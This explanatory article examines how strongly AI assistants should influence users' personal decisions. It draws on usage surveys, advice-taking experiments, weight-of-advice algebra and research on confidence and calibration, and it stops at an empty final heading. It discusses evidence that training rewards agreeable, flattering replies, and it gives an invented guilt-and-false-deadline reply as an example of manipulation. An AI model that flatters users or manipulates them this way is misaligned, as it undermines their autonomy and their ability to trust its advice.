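# How much influence an AI assistant should have over users' personal decisions

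## Personal decisions, and what it means to influence them

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever it receives. People use assistants mostly for work, writing and looking things up, but they also ask whether to leave a job, end a relationship or start a treatment. These are personal decisions, which are choices about one's own life whose right answer depends partly on one's values. A reply can change what the person does, and the company that makes the assistant has considerable control over how strong that influence is. People disagree about how strong it should be. The debate draws on decades of experiments on how people take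 advice from each other, philosophical work on trusting someone else's judgement, and newer studies of the assistants themselves.

Suppose a nurse with a permanent hospital post is thinking of resigning and moving to another city, where their ageing parent lives alone. The nurse describes the situation to an assistant and asks, "Should I go?"

### The two parts of the nurse's decision

The factual part of the decision includes both facts and forecasts, such as how many months a new post will take to find, what rent will cost, whether the old hospital would rehire the nurse, and how fast the parent's health is likely to fail. The value part is how much each outcome matters to the nurse, including how being near the parent compares with keeping colleagues, seniority and a settled life.

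Decision theory has a compact way of putting the two together. The worth of an option is the sum, over everything that might happen if one takes it, of the probability of each outcome multiplied by its value to the person choosing:

worth of option = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

The factual part supplies the probability of each outcome, and the value part supplies how much each outcome matters to the person deciding. Suppose moving would certainly leave the nurse £4,000 a year poorer and give the two of them three evenings a week together, and nothing else would change. The nurse should go if she or he would give up £10,000 a year for those evenings, but should stay if they are worth only £1,000. Even with perfect information about jobs and rents, an assistant could not tell which advice was right without learning how much the nurse valued the evenings.

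In practice, the parts are harder to separate. "I would be miserable in that city" is mostly a forecast of the nurse's own feelings, though it sounds like a statement of values, and people get such forecasts wrong. Most people also haven't settled how much an evening with a parent is worth to them before they ask for help. They work it out while deciding, partly by talking, so the assistant's reply can shape the values it is supposed to serve.

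Mistakes about the two parts also differ in how easily the nurse can discover them. If the assistant gets the rent wrong, the nurse will find out from the first few listings. If a reply shifts the nurse's sense of what a grown child owes a parent, the nurse may never notice the shift, and later events may not show that it was a mistake.

### How many people ask

Questions like the nurse's make up a small share of what people type into assistants, but their total number is large. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000. It then used an automatic classifier to pick out conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, excluding general questions and requests for objective information.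 About 38,000 conversations qualified, or roughly 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The study counted conversations that fit more than one category, as the nurse's would, under their most prominent topic. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages as "Asking", but that category includes requests for information of every kind.

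Surveys count people instead of conversations, and their results vary with the wording. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of American adults said in February 2026 that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. That is around one chatbot user in five, since Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that only about half of American adults use chatbots at all. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about "personal advice" a month later and got 15%. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports 27%, but this covers all social, emotional and personal uses, which Newsday notes include entertainment and romantic chats. Of that 27%, 53% said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. This is about 14% of adults, close to Quinnipiac's figure.

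British figures are a little higher. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* (2025) reports a poll from July 2025. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that an Opinium poll of 2,000 adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, put the share at 21% in October 2026, and at 42% among Generation Z adults. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 31% of those who use a chatbot at least weekly use it at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. Weekly users made up about 68% of the sample, which would mean 21% of all adults. But the sample came from an online panel, and 93% of it had tried a chatbot. Enock and Margetts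 cite an Ipsos study for the BBC in which only 35% of the public reported weekly use. Applying the same 31% to that figure would give about 11% of the public.

So between a tenth and a fifth of adults in the two countries seems a fair estimate. The total is higher when medical questions are included. Pew Research Center and Quinnipiac University each found that 20% of American adults use AI for medical advice. A poll by the health research organisation KFF, covered in KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), found that 29% used it at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024.

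People who ask AI for personal advice differ from the general public. Among the weekly users whom Enock and Margetts surveyed, the odds of seeking personal support fell by about 26% with each decade of age, and men's odds were about 32% lower than other people's. In the whole sample, 38% said they would trust a chatbot at least somewhat about personal relationships, compared with 90% for friends and family. Yet in the Opinium poll, 54% of those who use AI for personal advice called it more helpful than their friends and family. Both results can be true because people who found the advice useless have presumably stopped asking for it.

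Usage data cannot show how AI affects people's decisions. Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, and some said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. But the transcripts do not show whether anyone changed their mind or whom they would have asked otherwise.

### How an assistant's answers are shaped

Before the nurse typed anything, training had determined much of the reply. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with an answer, a joke or five more questions, so developers train it further on what a good answer looks like.

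The main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on people's ratings. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for assistants that serve long-term well-being, explains that raters choose which candidate responses they prefer, and training then makes responses like those more likely. This works well when a rater can judge success immediately, such as by checking whether computer code runs. But a rater comparing two replies to the nurse can't know how the move turned out. Training therefore favours whichever reply reads better that day, which, Anderson and colleagues argue, tends to be the more agreeable one. They add that companies rarely observe what happens after a conversation ends, and that delayed outcomes such as regret are hard to turn into a training signal even when someone measures them.

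Developers also write rules and train models to follow them. Anthropic's rules, which it calls a constitution, include honesty and preserving the user's autonomy among their standards for guidance. To improve the relationship advice given by the models it was preparing in early 2026, Anthropic wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways real users push back. The model produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of the model graded how well it had followed the constitution. This method lets a developer train for something other than a rater's immediate approval, though the result can be no better than the rules and the grader.

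The instructions a model receives with a conversation can also affect how much advice it gives. A business that builds a product on a model can place instructions before the user's first message, usually out of sight, and users can often add their own. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such instructions in a trial with 2,302 UK adults, most of whom later said they had followed the advice they got. Participants talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while the researchers varied a few lines of instructions that participants never saw. The researchers then measured how many suggestions the user could act on, relative to the length of the conversation. Instructions to give actionable advice raised the number, and instructions drawn from safe practice in psychological therapy lowered it. Both effects were small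 (coefficients of 0.02 and −0.04 in the statistical model, compared with 0.52 for the gap between advice conversations and control chats about hobbies).

Among the weekly users in the survey by Enock and Margetts, 74.8% said they do not change the tone settings, so most people get answers in whatever manner the developer chose. This is one way an assistant differs from a friend with strong opinions, whose bias reaches only a handful of people, who also have other friends with different biases. If an assistant slightly favoured moving home for one's parents, that bias would affect its answers to everyone who asked, and the developer might not know it was there.

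### Information, advice, persuasion and manipulation

Given the same facts, the assistant could send the nurse quite different kinds of reply. They are easiest to tell apart by how they influence the reader, since people disagree about whether an assistant intends anything at all. The figures in the sample replies are invented.

Giving information means supplying facts and forecasts relevant to the decision without recommending an option. For example, an assistant might say, "Hospitals in that city are advertising about forty posts at your grade, and most fill within ten weeks. A one-bedroom flat near your parent costs around £1,100 a month, which is £250 more than you pay now."

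Advice adds a recommendation, which the nurse can take or leave. The assistant might say, "From what you've told me, I would go, but I'd ask your hospital for a six-month career break first, so that you can come back if it doesn't work out." A recommendation cannot rest on facts alone. This one assumes a certain importance for time with the parent, which the assistant either inferred from what the nurse wrote or filled in from somewhere else. The assistant could also let the nurse judge that importance by saying, "If missing these years would trouble you more than losing the post, go."

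Persuasion is an attempt to get the nurse to favor an option by giving reasons for it, often against resistance. Suppose the nurse says that ten years of seniority are too much to lose, and the assistant replies, "I'd think again about that. You could rebuild most of your seniority in three or four years. You mentioned your parent has had two falls since the spring, and you may not have three or four years left together." The assistant is pressing a case, but with reasons that the nurse can examine and reject.

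Manipulation bypasses the nurse's judgement, through false beliefs or by exploiting guilt, fear or haste. A manipulative reply might invent a deadline and say, "A loving child wouldn't need to ask. The good posts will be gone by Friday, and if something happens while you're still making lists, you will never forgive yourself." A rough test is whether a reply would still influence the nurse if the nurse saw exactly how it worked. The persuasive reply would, because the falls happened and the nurse can still decide that they do not settle the matter. The manipulative one would lose most of its influence once the nurse learned that the deadline was false.

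The test leaves some hard cases. A reply is not manipulative just because it provokes emotion. Two falls are frightening, and a reply that left the nurse feeling nothing about them would not have conveyed how serious they were. Selective omission is harder to judge. A reply could list the forty vacancies without mentioning that most are night shifts. Every sentence would be true and the reply would pass for information, but it would steer the nurse as surely as an argument would, and the nurse would be less likely to object.

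The kind of influence is also distinct from its strength. Persuasive force is how strongly an answer pushes the user towards one option, through its content, confidence, framing or repetition. Manipulation differs from honest persuasion in kind, and it can be the weaker of the two. A hint of guilt may have little effect on the nurse, while a well-made honest argument may change the nurse's mind. Plain information can also have great force, for example if the only fact the nurse lacked was that the parent's doctor expects a rapid decline.

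Manipulation damages autonomy. A person decides autonomously when the decision rests on their own values and on reasons they have had a fair chance to weigh, free of deception and of pressure they would reject if they recognised it. By this definition, a person can be influenced and still be autonomous, as when a nurse changes course after hearing a good argument. An assistant does not necessarily respect autonomy by doing as it is told. Anderson and colleagues complain that current assistants treat the user's choice as "do what I say", and argue that assistants should instead leave the user in control while still being able to challenge a plan or point out its drawbacks.

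That leaves room for disagreement about how the assistant should answer the nurse. A reply that gives only information might protect the nurse's autonomy, but it might also abandon someone who wanted a second opinion and had nobody else to ask. A firm recommendation might supply that opinion, or it might settle a question about love and duty that the assistant had no right to settle. Some users also ask outright for a verdict (an oracle-style request), and withholding one overrides their choice. The open questions are how far the reply should influence the nurse, on which part of the decision, and by what means.

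## How much weight people give to advice, and how much it deserves

How hard an assistant should press its view depends partly on what people do with advice. The assistant has a reason to hold back if the nurse would follow any firm suggestion, but if the nurse would dismiss even a sound forecast, a tentative answer could leave them without a salary for months. Psychologists have measured how people respond to advice since the 1990s, mostly on questions with a correct answer. They usually find that people shift their answers towards the advice and become more accurate as a result, but would do better if they shifted further.

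### The judge–advisor experiment

In these studies the judge is the person who has to decide, and the adviser is whoever (or whatever) supplies an opinion. The judge answers a question with a number, sees the adviser's number, and then gives a final answer, with complete freedom to use the advice or ignore it. The researchers then work out how much of the gap the judge closed:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

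Suppose the nurse expects a job search to take 3 months, an adviser says 8, and the nurse settles on 5. The nurse has moved 2 months out of a possible 5, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean the nurse ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean the nurse adopted it completely.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a typical experiment. Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events. They then saw each question again, with their own earlier answer and another student's, drawn at random from a pool of fifty, and gave a final answer. They were not told the correct dates during the experiment, but they earned a small bonus for each final answer with a smaller than average error. On average, they gave the other student's answer a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5.

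Yaniv's sample question shows how much accuracy a judge can lose this way. The judge guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the guesses are wrong by 36 and 39 years, but their midpoint is wrong by less than two. A judge who gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would answer 1885 and still be 16 years out. The example favors averaging because the errors fall on opposite sides of the truth and nearly cancel. When both guesses are too late, the midpoint's error is the average of the two errors.

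### The weight that advice deserves

The weight of advice measures how much advice influences people, and a high weight isn't good if the advice is bad. Finding the best weight takes a little algebra.

Call the true length of the job search T. The nurse's estimate is T + u and the adviser's is T + a, where u and a are errors that average out to zero over many such questions. Their typical sizes are the standard deviations σᵤ and σₐ. The correlation between them, ρ, is above zero when the nurse and the adviser tend to go wrong in the same direction. If the nurse gives the advice a weight w, the final estimate is (1 − w)(T + u) + w(T + a), and its error is (1 − w)u + wa. The expected square of that error is:

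(1 − w)²σᵤ² + w²σₐ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσᵤσₐ

Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones, which suits a nurse who could manage an extra month without pay but not an extra six. As w changes, the expression traces a U-shaped curve. At the bottom of the U its slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)σᵤ² + 2wσₐ² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσᵤσₐ = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight, w*:

w* = (σᵤ² − ρσᵤσₐ) / (σᵤ² + σₐ² − 2ρσᵤσₐ)

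If the nurse and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If each person's errors have a standard deviation of 4 months, averaging the two estimates cuts the error variance (the expected squared error) from 16 to 8.

Now suppose the adviser is more accurate, with a standard deviation of 2 months against the nurse's 4, and the errors are still independent. Then w* = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8. The nurse should move 80% of the way to the adviser's estimate, because the nurse's own estimate still contains some information that the adviser's lacks. The error variance falls to 3.2, compared with 4 if the nurse simply adopted the advice.

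The answer changes again if the same two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely on the same patchy vacancy figures. Then w* = (16 − 4) / (16 + 4 − 8) = 1, so the nurse should switch entirely to the adviser's number. With these values, the nurse's error equals the adviser's error plus some unrelated noise, so giving the nurse's estimate any weight would only add noise.

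When two people are equally accurate, however, the formula gives a weight of 0.5 for any correlation short of a perfect one. Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging, but correlation alone is no reason to discount advice from an equally accurate person. No weight can remove a bias that both people have. Yaniv points out that averages settle near the truth only if the bias is zero or fairly small. If everybody underestimates how long job searches take, the average of their estimates will also be too short.

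### How much weight people actually give

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest summary of these experiments. It pooled 346 results from 129 independent datasets, with 17,296 participants, and found an average weight of 39%. The best predictor of weight was how the researchers had described the adviser. People gave advice a weight of 32% when the description suggested it was low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' country made no detectable difference, though very few studies included children or people over 65.

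The true averages are probably somewhat lower. The pooled results showed signs of publication bias, so studies that found low weights may have gone unpublished. One correction for this lowers the figure for high-quality advisers to 41%, although the signs of bias were weak in that group alone. Researchers also usually record a zero when someone moves away from the advice, which counts people who react against an adviser the same as people who ignore one.

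Giving advice a low weight is egocentric discounting only if the adviser deserved more. There is a strong case that neutral advisers do, since they are typically other participants in the same study. Someone drawn at random from one's own group is, on average, as accurate as oneself, so the best weight is 0.5. If the two people's errors are independent, a weight of 0.37 would be right only if the adviser's typical error were about 30% larger than the judge's. One or two people in a group might be that much more accurate than everyone else, but it is impossible for every member to be.

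The cost of discounting depends on the adviser. It grows with the square of the distance from the best weight:

extra error variance = (w − w*)² × (σᵤ² + σₐ² − 2ρσᵤσₐ)

Small departures from the best weight therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but large ones reduce it a good deal. The table applies this to the three cases above, using the average weights people gave to neutral and high-quality advisers.

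| User's and adviser's error SD | Correlation | Best weight | Lowest error variance | Weight people give | Error variance at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.37 | 8.5 |
| 4 and 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.48 | 5.2 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.48 | 7.2 |

When the person and the adviser are equally accurate, discounting hardly matters, because the person still gets nearly all the benefit of a second opinion. Discounting does far more harm when the adviser is much better. In the second row, a person would do better to adopt the advice without thinking (4.0) than to weigh it in the usual way (5.2). Bailey and colleagues describe 48% as close to the rational 50%, but they also allow that a high-quality adviser may deserve more than half. If the adviser's errors are half the size of the person's, 48% is much too low.

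People can also give advice too much weight. If the adviser's and judge's errors are independent, with standard deviations of 8 and 4, the best weight for the advice is 20%, and the 32% that people gave to advisers with poor descriptions would be too high. The average weights people give fall between about a third and a half, while the weight that advice deserves can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. This comparison is rough, because advisers with the same description, such as "novice", can differ in accuracy. But it suggests that people respond too weakly to the quality of advice, as well as favouring their own view.

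### When people know how good the adviser is

In most of these experiments the judge knows little about the adviser, so caution may be sensible. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without that uncertainty. For half a second, 89 participants watched a cloud of dots, some drifting in one direction and the rest appearing and disappearing at random. They marked the direction of drift and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, marked a final direction and learned the true one. An answer within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as correct.

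Each participant worked through 54 rounds with each of seven advisers, which the researchers built from the participant's own record. One adviser was right 20 percentage points more often than the participant, another 20 points less often, and a third matched the participant in every respect. The other four were as accurate as the participant but differed in confidence or in how well their confidence tracked the truth. In the first experiment, 46 people had to learn each adviser's quality from the results. In the second, 43 people also saw their own accuracy and the adviser's before each set of rounds.

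The advisers were, on average, about as accurate as the participants, so the average weight given to advice should have been close to 0.5. It was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. Telling participants how good each adviser was did not, overall, bring them closer to the best use of the advice.

The advice still raised the share of correct answers in the first experiment from 42% to 51%, and even the least accurate adviser did not make people less accurate. People fell furthest short of what they could have scored when they had the best adviser. They scored 6 points lower than if they had copied all of the adviser's answers, and 12 points lower than a statistical model that made the best use of everything they could see. In the second experiment, people knew beforehand that this adviser was better than they were, but the gaps were still 4 and 10 points.

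The shortfall arose partly because people generally favoured their own answers. The rest came from the same weak response to quality that appears in the pooled results. Regression estimates from the first experiment suggest that a 20-point advantage in accuracy should have increased an adviser's weight by about 0.17, but increased it by only about 0.06. Zonca and colleagues interpret this as difficulty in using general knowledge about an adviser to make adjustments on a particular question. People also differed widely in how well they used advice. The best third improved by 13 points on average, while the worst third gained between nothing and 2 points from most advisers.

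The maker of an AI assistant could reasonably guess from the experiment that publishing accuracy figures will not be enough to make people weigh the assistant's answers properly, though the experiment differed greatly from the nurse's situation. Its participants made hundreds of judgements too quickly to reason about them, and found out after each one whether they were right. The nurse will resign once, and may wait a year to learn whether the forecast was accurate.

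### Why people discount advice

Four explanations have attracted most of the research, and they are compatible with one another.

Yaniv argues that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. The nurse might have estimated 3 months because a colleague found a post in ten weeks, but doesn't know why the adviser said 8. If people weight opinions by the evidence they can recall, they will favour their own. Consistent with this explanation, Yaniv found that people who knew more about a subject gave advice less weight. But the finding is equally consistent with sensible behaviour, because knowledgeable people are more accurate and should give advice less weight.

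Other tests suggest that the idea is not a full explanation. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, point to experiments in which people discounted advice about unfamiliar situations, where they had hardly more evidence for their own view than for the adviser's. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave 157 British general practitioners a computer program's estimates of how likely hypothetical patients were to have bowel cancer. Half of the doctors first read how the program's estimates were derived and how well they had performed, but this made no detectable difference to how far the doctors shifted their own estimates. This is only a partial test, because the doctors learned about the program in general and not why it had given 12% for a particular patient. An AI assistant usually gives reasons for a particular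 answer, often at length, so if Yaniv is even partly right, people should discount its advice less than a number given without reasons.

Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one already has in mind and adjust too little. Consistent with this, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who put off forming their own opinion used other people's estimates more evenly and became more accurate. But Wang and Du note that people also discount advice they receive before seeing the question, when they have no first estimate to adjust from. In addition, many people do not change their estimate at all and some adopt the advice completely, whereas anchoring suggests that most would adjust a little.

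People may also think they are better than the adviser. In one study, Wang and Du asked 94 people to estimate the number of coins in photographs of a glass, and blurred the photographs for about half of them. Blurring lowered people's confidence in their own estimates and raised the weight they gave to advice from 0.36 to 0.45. Zonca and colleagues likewise found more discounting among participants whose confidence most exceeded their accuracy. But overrating oneself relative to the adviser cannot be the whole cause. In Zonca and colleagues' first experiment, participants estimated that they had been right 55% of the time and the advisers 56%. Both estimates were about 10 points too high, but they were close enough to justify giving the advice equal weight, and the same participants gave it a weight of only 0.36.

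The last explanation is distrust of the adviser. Discounting advice can be sensible if advisers sometimes mislead, take too little care or misunderstand the question. Trust does affect how much weight people give to advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, proposed that people form a reputation for each adviser, and that this works alongside discounting. In one of their experiments, as Pálfi and colleagues report it, people gave an average weight of 0.26 to a poor adviser and 0.52 to a good one. Wang and Du found a wider gap, 0.20 against 0.51, between an adviser described as an untrained novice and one described as trained and capable. The trained adviser's estimates were better and also closer to participants' initial estimates, but the gap remained when Wang and Du controlled for closeness.

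People can distrust advice simply because it is far from their own estimate. Someone who thinks a town is 10 miles away will adjust slightly if told it is 15, but if told it is 80 will wonder whether they or the adviser is badly wrong. Yaniv found that students gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate. The doctors, by contrast, moved further when the program's figure was further from their own, and this effect weakened only slightly at large distances. If ordinary users are more like Yaniv's students, an assistant will have the least proportional effect on the users whose views are furthest from its advice, including some who have the most to gain from it.

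Still, distrust does not explain the results of Zonca and colleagues, because their advisers had no motive to deceive anyone and participants could check the record after every round. Wang and Du propose that confidence and trust together affect how much weight people give to advice. In their first study, ratings of the two accounted for about half of the differences between people in that weight. The timing of the trust ratings weakens this evidence, because participants gave them after using or ignoring the advice and may have been justifying what they had just done.

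The most useful experiment for choosing between these explanations may come from *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011), which varied only whether one of the estimates was the participant's own. People combining two other people's estimates tended to average them, while people revising their own estimate after seeing someone else's often ignored the advice, even though they had received the same feedback about past accuracy. Hidden reasons, confidence and distrust seem to affect how strongly people prefer their own estimates, but don't fully explain the preference.

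People also take advice for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave participants different amounts of training in estimating from a map how many cattle a virus had infected. Participants mostly gave advice a weight between 0.2 and 0.3, and took more of it from advisers with more experience than themselves. But even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help altogether. Experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious. Someone facing a frightening decision may lean on an assistant for the same reason. The extra weight would then reflect the person's fear, and would be just as great if the advice were poor.

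### Ignoring, averaging and adopting

Few people give advice a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, even when that is the average. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for revising judgment*, found that people mainly either choose one estimate, their own or the adviser's, or average the two. The average weight comes from combining many answers that ignore the advice with some that meet it halfway and a few that adopt it.

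The same was true of the doctors, though they adopted advice much more often. Their average weight was 0.54, but they landed near the middle (a weight between 0.4 and 0.6) in only 12% of cases. They kept their own estimate in 29% of cases and adopted the program's in 27%. According to Pálfi and colleagues, people in earlier studies typically adopted the advice less than 10% of the time and landed near the middle about 20%.

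Because people differ in how they weigh advice, discounting it hurts accuracy more than the average weight suggests. Suppose a hundred people each have a different adviser, and everyone's estimates are equally accurate, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 4. If each person gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the error variance is 9.3. If instead 50 people ignore the advice, 40 average it with their own estimate and 10 adopt it, the average weight is still 0.3, but the error variance is 12.8, because 60 people relied on one estimate and gained nothing from the other.

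Choosing one estimate can be better than averaging if people are good at telling which to trust. Soll and Larrick analysed this with their PAR model. The letters stand for probability, accuracy and redundancy, which are roughly the chance of picking the better source, how much better it is, and how far the two sources repeat each other's errors. In the nurse's case, with standard deviations of 4 and 2 and independent errors, the average has an error variance of 5. The adviser's estimate alone has a variance of 4, and the nurse's first estimate has 16. To beat the average by choosing, the nurse must pick the better source more than about 92% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is less accurate and the threshold falls to 75%.

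Those conditions are demanding, and Soll and Larrick were surprised to find that averaging was the more effective strategy. For an assistant, the variation in how users respond to advice matters as much as the average response. A reply that moves users by 40% on average may leave half of them unmoved, while some of the others adopt its view entirely. A single adjustment to how firmly the assistant speaks could not suit both groups.

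### From estimates to personal decisions

Bailey and colleagues looked only at numerical estimates, not at choices between different kinds of option. The nurse must either move to another city or stay, and advice given only a modest weight in an estimate can still decide that choice. Suppose the nurse has savings for 4 months and would resign without a new post only if the search were likely to take less than that. The nurse would resign at the first estimate of 3 months but stay at the revised estimate of 5, so advice with a weight of 0.4 reverses the decision. Any weight above 0.2 would do the same. Evidence that people discount forecasts therefore does not show that an assistant has little influence on what they do.

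Even for the factual part, the benchmark of 0.5 needs care because it assumes two people who are equally good at answering the same question. In the laboratory they usually have the same evidence, but the nurse knows things that an assistant does not, such as how the last move went and what the parent is like on a bad day. The best weight for the assistant's advice could be well under a half on a forecast that depends on these, and close to 1 on rents or hiring times, where an assistant may have far more to draw on. The nurse also went looking for advice, whereas most of the experiments supplied it unasked. Fewer than 5% of the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled looked at optional advice.

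The experiments provide the least evidence about the value part of a decision, but one result from Bailey and colleagues seems relevant. When the adviser was described neutrally, people gave advice a weight of 55% on subjective or uncertain questions, against 35% on questions with one objectively correct answer. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people may feel less sure of themselves on the first kind of question, or may treat agreement with others as the standard of a good answer. If the same pattern held for values, people would be most open to influence on the questions where an adviser has the weakest claim to know better.

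But the category is too broad to support that conclusion. It combines forecasts of coffee sales and share prices, which can later be checked against the outcome, with ratings of doctors, career decisions and a car purchase. A forecast of next month's coffee sales is uncertain, but it does not depend on what the forecaster cares about. The weights also vary widely: 0.27 in one study of share prices, 0.43 and 0.65 in two studies of career decisions by Chinese students, and 0.71 for the car purchase.

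Suppose the nurse would give up £3,000 a year for three evenings a week with the parent. The assistant says that most people in this position would give up £8,000, and the nurse settles on £5,000. The formula again gives a weight of 0.4. But here there is no true figure T, so there are no error variances to compare and there is no best weight. Staying at £3,000 would therefore not be egocentric discounting. If the nurse went all the way to £8,000, the weight of advice would be 1 whether they had recognised something about their own priorities or had only given in to what other people are supposed to feel.

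## What an adviser's confidence does to the listener

In many experiments on how much weight people give to advice, the advice was only a number. Outside the laboratory, advisers also convey how sure they are. The developer of an AI assistant can change how confident it sounds without changing any fact or forecast in its replies, and this is one of the easiest ways to make them more or less persuasive. Listeners respond most to an adviser's confidence when they cannot check the advice, which is usually the case when they ask about their own lives.

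### The confidence heuristic

Suppose one adviser tells the nurse, "It will take eight months," and another says, "Maybe eight months, but I'm not sure." Most people would assume the more confident adviser knows more about hospital hiring. Psychologists call this assumption the confidence heuristic.

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students read forecasts by two fictional financial advisers, who gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate probabilities that matched the results reasonably well, and the other gave extreme ones. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident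 one. The students also tended to think that the extreme adviser knew more and had been right more often.

Trusting confident people is reasonable if they are usually right. In experiments by Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), the advisers were real participants who stated their own confidence, and the more confident ones had more influence. Their confidence also tended to match their accuracy, and they earned a reward when the person they advised was correct, which gave them a good reason to report their confidence honestly. But many professional advisers, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*, earn money when a client follows their advice, whether or not the advice is good.

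Sah and colleagues separated confidence from accuracy. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate five strangers' body weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each first estimate, a fictional adviser gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence, which averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others. Half the advisers were right all five times and the rest were always wrong. Participants who never learned the results gave the confident advisers' estimates a weight of 0.93 and the unconfident advisers' estimates a weight of 0.60, and the advisers' accuracy made no difference to how much weight they gave.

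Both weights are far above the usual average, probably because participants believed the adviser had seen full-body photographs. But the difference between the two weights came from the stated confidence alone.

Confidence also discouraged people from checking the adviser's accuracy. Some participants could give up a lottery ticket to find out how accurate the adviser had been. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. This reduced checking may help overconfident advisers escape detection.

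### What happens when the errors show

A confident adviser can lose more credibility than an unconfident one when people learn that both have made mistakes. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had people judge two witnesses to a car accident. As the British Psychological Society describes the experiment, people at first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about something they did earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

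Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) explain this by proposing that listeners presume a confident person has good grounds for confidence until they get evidence against it. When listeners can compare someone's confidence with the results, they judge the person by how well the two match. Making this comparison takes some sophistication. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults found informants less credible when their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not.

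In Sah and colleagues' study, participants who saw the results for free rated their advisers much as this account predicts. They gave confident advisers who were always wrong the lowest credibility ratings, 2.39 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for unconfident advisers who were always wrong. But the weight they gave the advice depended on whether the adviser had been right, with no reliable penalty for having been confidently wrong. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who had just watched an adviser get five estimates in a row wrong still moved 54% of the way towards that adviser's next estimates.

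So even quick, free and unambiguous feedback only partly corrects misplaced trust, and the nurse, who will resign only once, will get no such feedback.

### Calibration

These listeners were trying to judge calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated adviser makes claims with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are true. Measuring calibration requires many claims. In the invented example below, three advisers each make 200 forecasts and get 140 right.

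| Adviser | Stated confidence | Forecasts | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 70% | 200 | 140 (70%) | none |
| Discerning | 90% | 100 | 90 (90%) | none |
| Discerning | 50% | 100 | 50 (50%) | none |
| Overconfident | 90% | 200 | 140 (70%) | 20 points |

The even adviser is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell the nurse which forecasts to rely on. The discerning adviser is just as well calibrated and much more useful, because the nurse can plan around the 90% forecasts and keep some money in reserve for the others. The overconfident adviser is right as often as either of them, but someone who takes the 90% literally will find it wrong three times as often as they expect.

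Some listeners seem to think better of advisers who are selective about when to be confident or give advice. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that advisers can look more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence falls. People who think reflectively also rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. In an experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people who considered themselves experts were more likely to accept the advice an AI did give if it sometimes declined to advise, but only after they had seen it decline. The instructions had already described the AI as selective, but that description alone had no detectable effect.

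### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

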